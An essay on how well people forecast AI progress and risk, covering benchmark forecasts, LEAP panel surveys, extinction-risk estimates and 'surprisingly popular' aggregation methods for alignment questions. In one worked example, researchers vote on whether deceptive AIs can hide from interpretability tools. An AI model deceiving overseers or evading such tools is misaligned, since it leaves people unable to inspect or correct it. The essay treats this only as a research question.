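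Even Todd, who writes about AI and had forecast faster progress than most, underestimated it. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate of when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of Millennium Prize rank was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that even in mid-2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but according to Todd, it solved one in September.

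Todd chose which forecasts to review, and several come from the same few benchmarks, so the sample is not neutral. Company leaders also have inside information and can partly make their own predictions come true. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of extremely fast progress, is a useful check from the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's creators, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, and they later raised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%.

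Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment. They misjudged the technology more than its effects on society.

The Forecasting Research Institute now tracks such expectations through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them. Most of their forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads, and Todd's review suggests that this gap was largely the experts' mistake.

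In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panellists answered on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, narrowing the gap between the groups from 0.36 to 0.17. The groups converged more over nine months of AI news than they had over four months of argument in the tournament, although the questions were different and panellists could also read each other's published forecasts.

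Superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do on some questions. Their median year for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. They expected that at the end of 2026 the longest software task an AI could complete with that reliability would take a person about three and a half hours, but before the survey closed, METR had already reported a model that reached three hours and six minutes.

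### From capabilities to catastrophe

A good record of forecasting AI capabilities is some reason to trust a person's forecasts of AI catastrophe, because those depend partly on what AI will be able to do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median LEAP expert put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. Ignoring rates of progress in between, an expert who accepted those figures and gave rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%, and one who gave it an 80% chance should put it at 8.4%. An expert who has underestimated capabilities has therefore probably underestimated the risk too, by their own reasoning.

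Forecasters may also apply the same habits of thought to different questions. Sceptics in the 22-person study started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. If the same assumption led superforecasters to expect both slow progress on benchmarks and a low risk of extinction, its failure on benchmarks is a reason to trust it less when forecasting extinction.

Different expectations about AI capabilities explain only part of the disagreement. In the tournament, the median domain expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, nearly eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. By comparison, the LEAP experts' estimate of a smaller catastrophe was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The tournament participants who were most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. They mostly disagreed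 about what would follow from powerful AI, which benchmark scores don't test.

Forecasting AI capabilities may be a narrow skill. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves, and agents. His political and cultural forecasts, including a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, mostly failed. Nardo argues that extending a trend line can predict capabilities but not how the public will respond to warning signs or whether the United States and China will negotiate. Whether a misaligned AI causes a catastrophe depends partly on such responses.

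The skill of AI forecasters doesn't transfer automatically either. Alexander reports that they now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did much worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. An example of a conditional question is how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Most questions about alignment policy are also conditional.

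The tournament gives the only direct test so far. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This result doesn't rule out a modest relationship. Judging by the dropout rates, roughly 110 people finished, so the margin of error on a correlation would be about 0.19. The 38 questions were also a noisy measure of skill, because many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

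A funder could turn this into a rough calculation. Suppose she first gives the experts and the superforecasters equal weight on extinction from AI, so that her estimate is the average of theirs, 3% and 0.38%, or 1.7%. If she thinks there was a 60% chance that the group with better judgement about extinction would also do better on AI benchmarks, the experts' better results should raise their weight to 60% and her estimate to 2.0%. If she puts that chance at 90%, her estimate should rise to 2.7%. The tournament's correlations suggest a number nearer 60% than 90%. The benchmark results are a good reason to distrust a low estimate based on expecting slow progress, but only a weak reason to prefer one group's view of what powerful AI would do.

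### Rewarding answers that are more common than people expect

Some methods try to do without a known answer. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed asking people for their own answer and for the share of others who will give each answer. A respondent's score has two parts. One is

log(share who gave the respondent's answer / geometric mean of the shares people predicted for it)

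and the other rewards accurate predictions of the shares. An answer therefore scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted.

Bayesian truth serum gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. This makes honesty the best strategy, provided that the group is large and the others are honest too. People's own opinions are evidence about what others think, so people who hold an opinion usually give a higher estimate of how common it is than people who don't. Each respondent should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their true opinion is, and expect to score higher by giving it. The "truth" in the name means sincerity, and a whole panel could be sincere but wrong.

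Prelec, Seung and McCoy went further in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). They proposed choosing the answer that is "surprisingly popular", meaning the one whose actual share exceeds its predicted share by the most. Suppose 100 people say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (It isn't; the capital is Harrisburg.) Sixty-five say yes and expect 90% of the group to agree with them. The other 35 say no, but they know that this is a common mistake and expect 80% to say yes:

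| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65% | 86.5% | −21.5 points |
| No | 35% | 13.5% | +21.5 points |

The rule picks the right answer even though the majority is wrong. Suppose 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and 65% say yes when it isn't. Nobody is completely sure which is true, so people's average prediction of the yes share falls between 65% and 95%. If the actual share is below that average, Philadelphia is probably not the capital. Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made about 21% fewer errors than a majority vote.

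The rule could work on an alignment question if a minority knew something important and also knew that most people hadn't heard of it. Researchers who had seen an unpublished test of an interpretability tool would be in this position. In the larger disputes, the camps have argued with each other for years, and their estimates of each other's size may have nothing to do with who is right.

Suppose 80 out of 100 researchers think deceptive AIs can hide from interpretability tools and 20 think they can't. If the 80 expect 10% of the group to disagree with them, and the 20 correctly expect their own share to be 20%, the average prediction for the minority view is 12%. That view is more popular than predicted, so the rule picks it. If the 80 instead expect 30% to disagree, the average prediction is 28%, and the rule picks the majority view, even though the researchers' opinions about the tools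 are the same. If someone had recently published a poll, everyone might predict 20%, and neither view would be more popular than predicted.

Karger and colleagues found some evidence of such misjudgements in the tournament, where the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of the risk. A rule of this kind would therefore favour the lower forecasts. But the worried participants may have assumed that others thought as they did, a common error that doesn't show they were wrong about AI.

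*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's judgements about questions that nobody can check, but this has the same problem. In the tournament, the people who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. They may have been better forecasters in general, or they may have found the typical answer easier to predict because their own was close to it.

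Predictions about other people are also easy to misread. An early LEAP question asked what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030. The institute at first presented the results as the probabilities of the scenarios, but revised its report after the criticism set out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 20% for the rapid scenario if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose it.

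An organiser could try the surprisingly popular rule on questions whose answers are known but not yet public. An AI company might test an interpretability tool, give the result to an outsider to hold, and ask a panel of alignment researchers to vote on what the result was and predict each other's votes. After a few dozen such tests, the organiser could compare the rule's accuracy with that of a majority vote.
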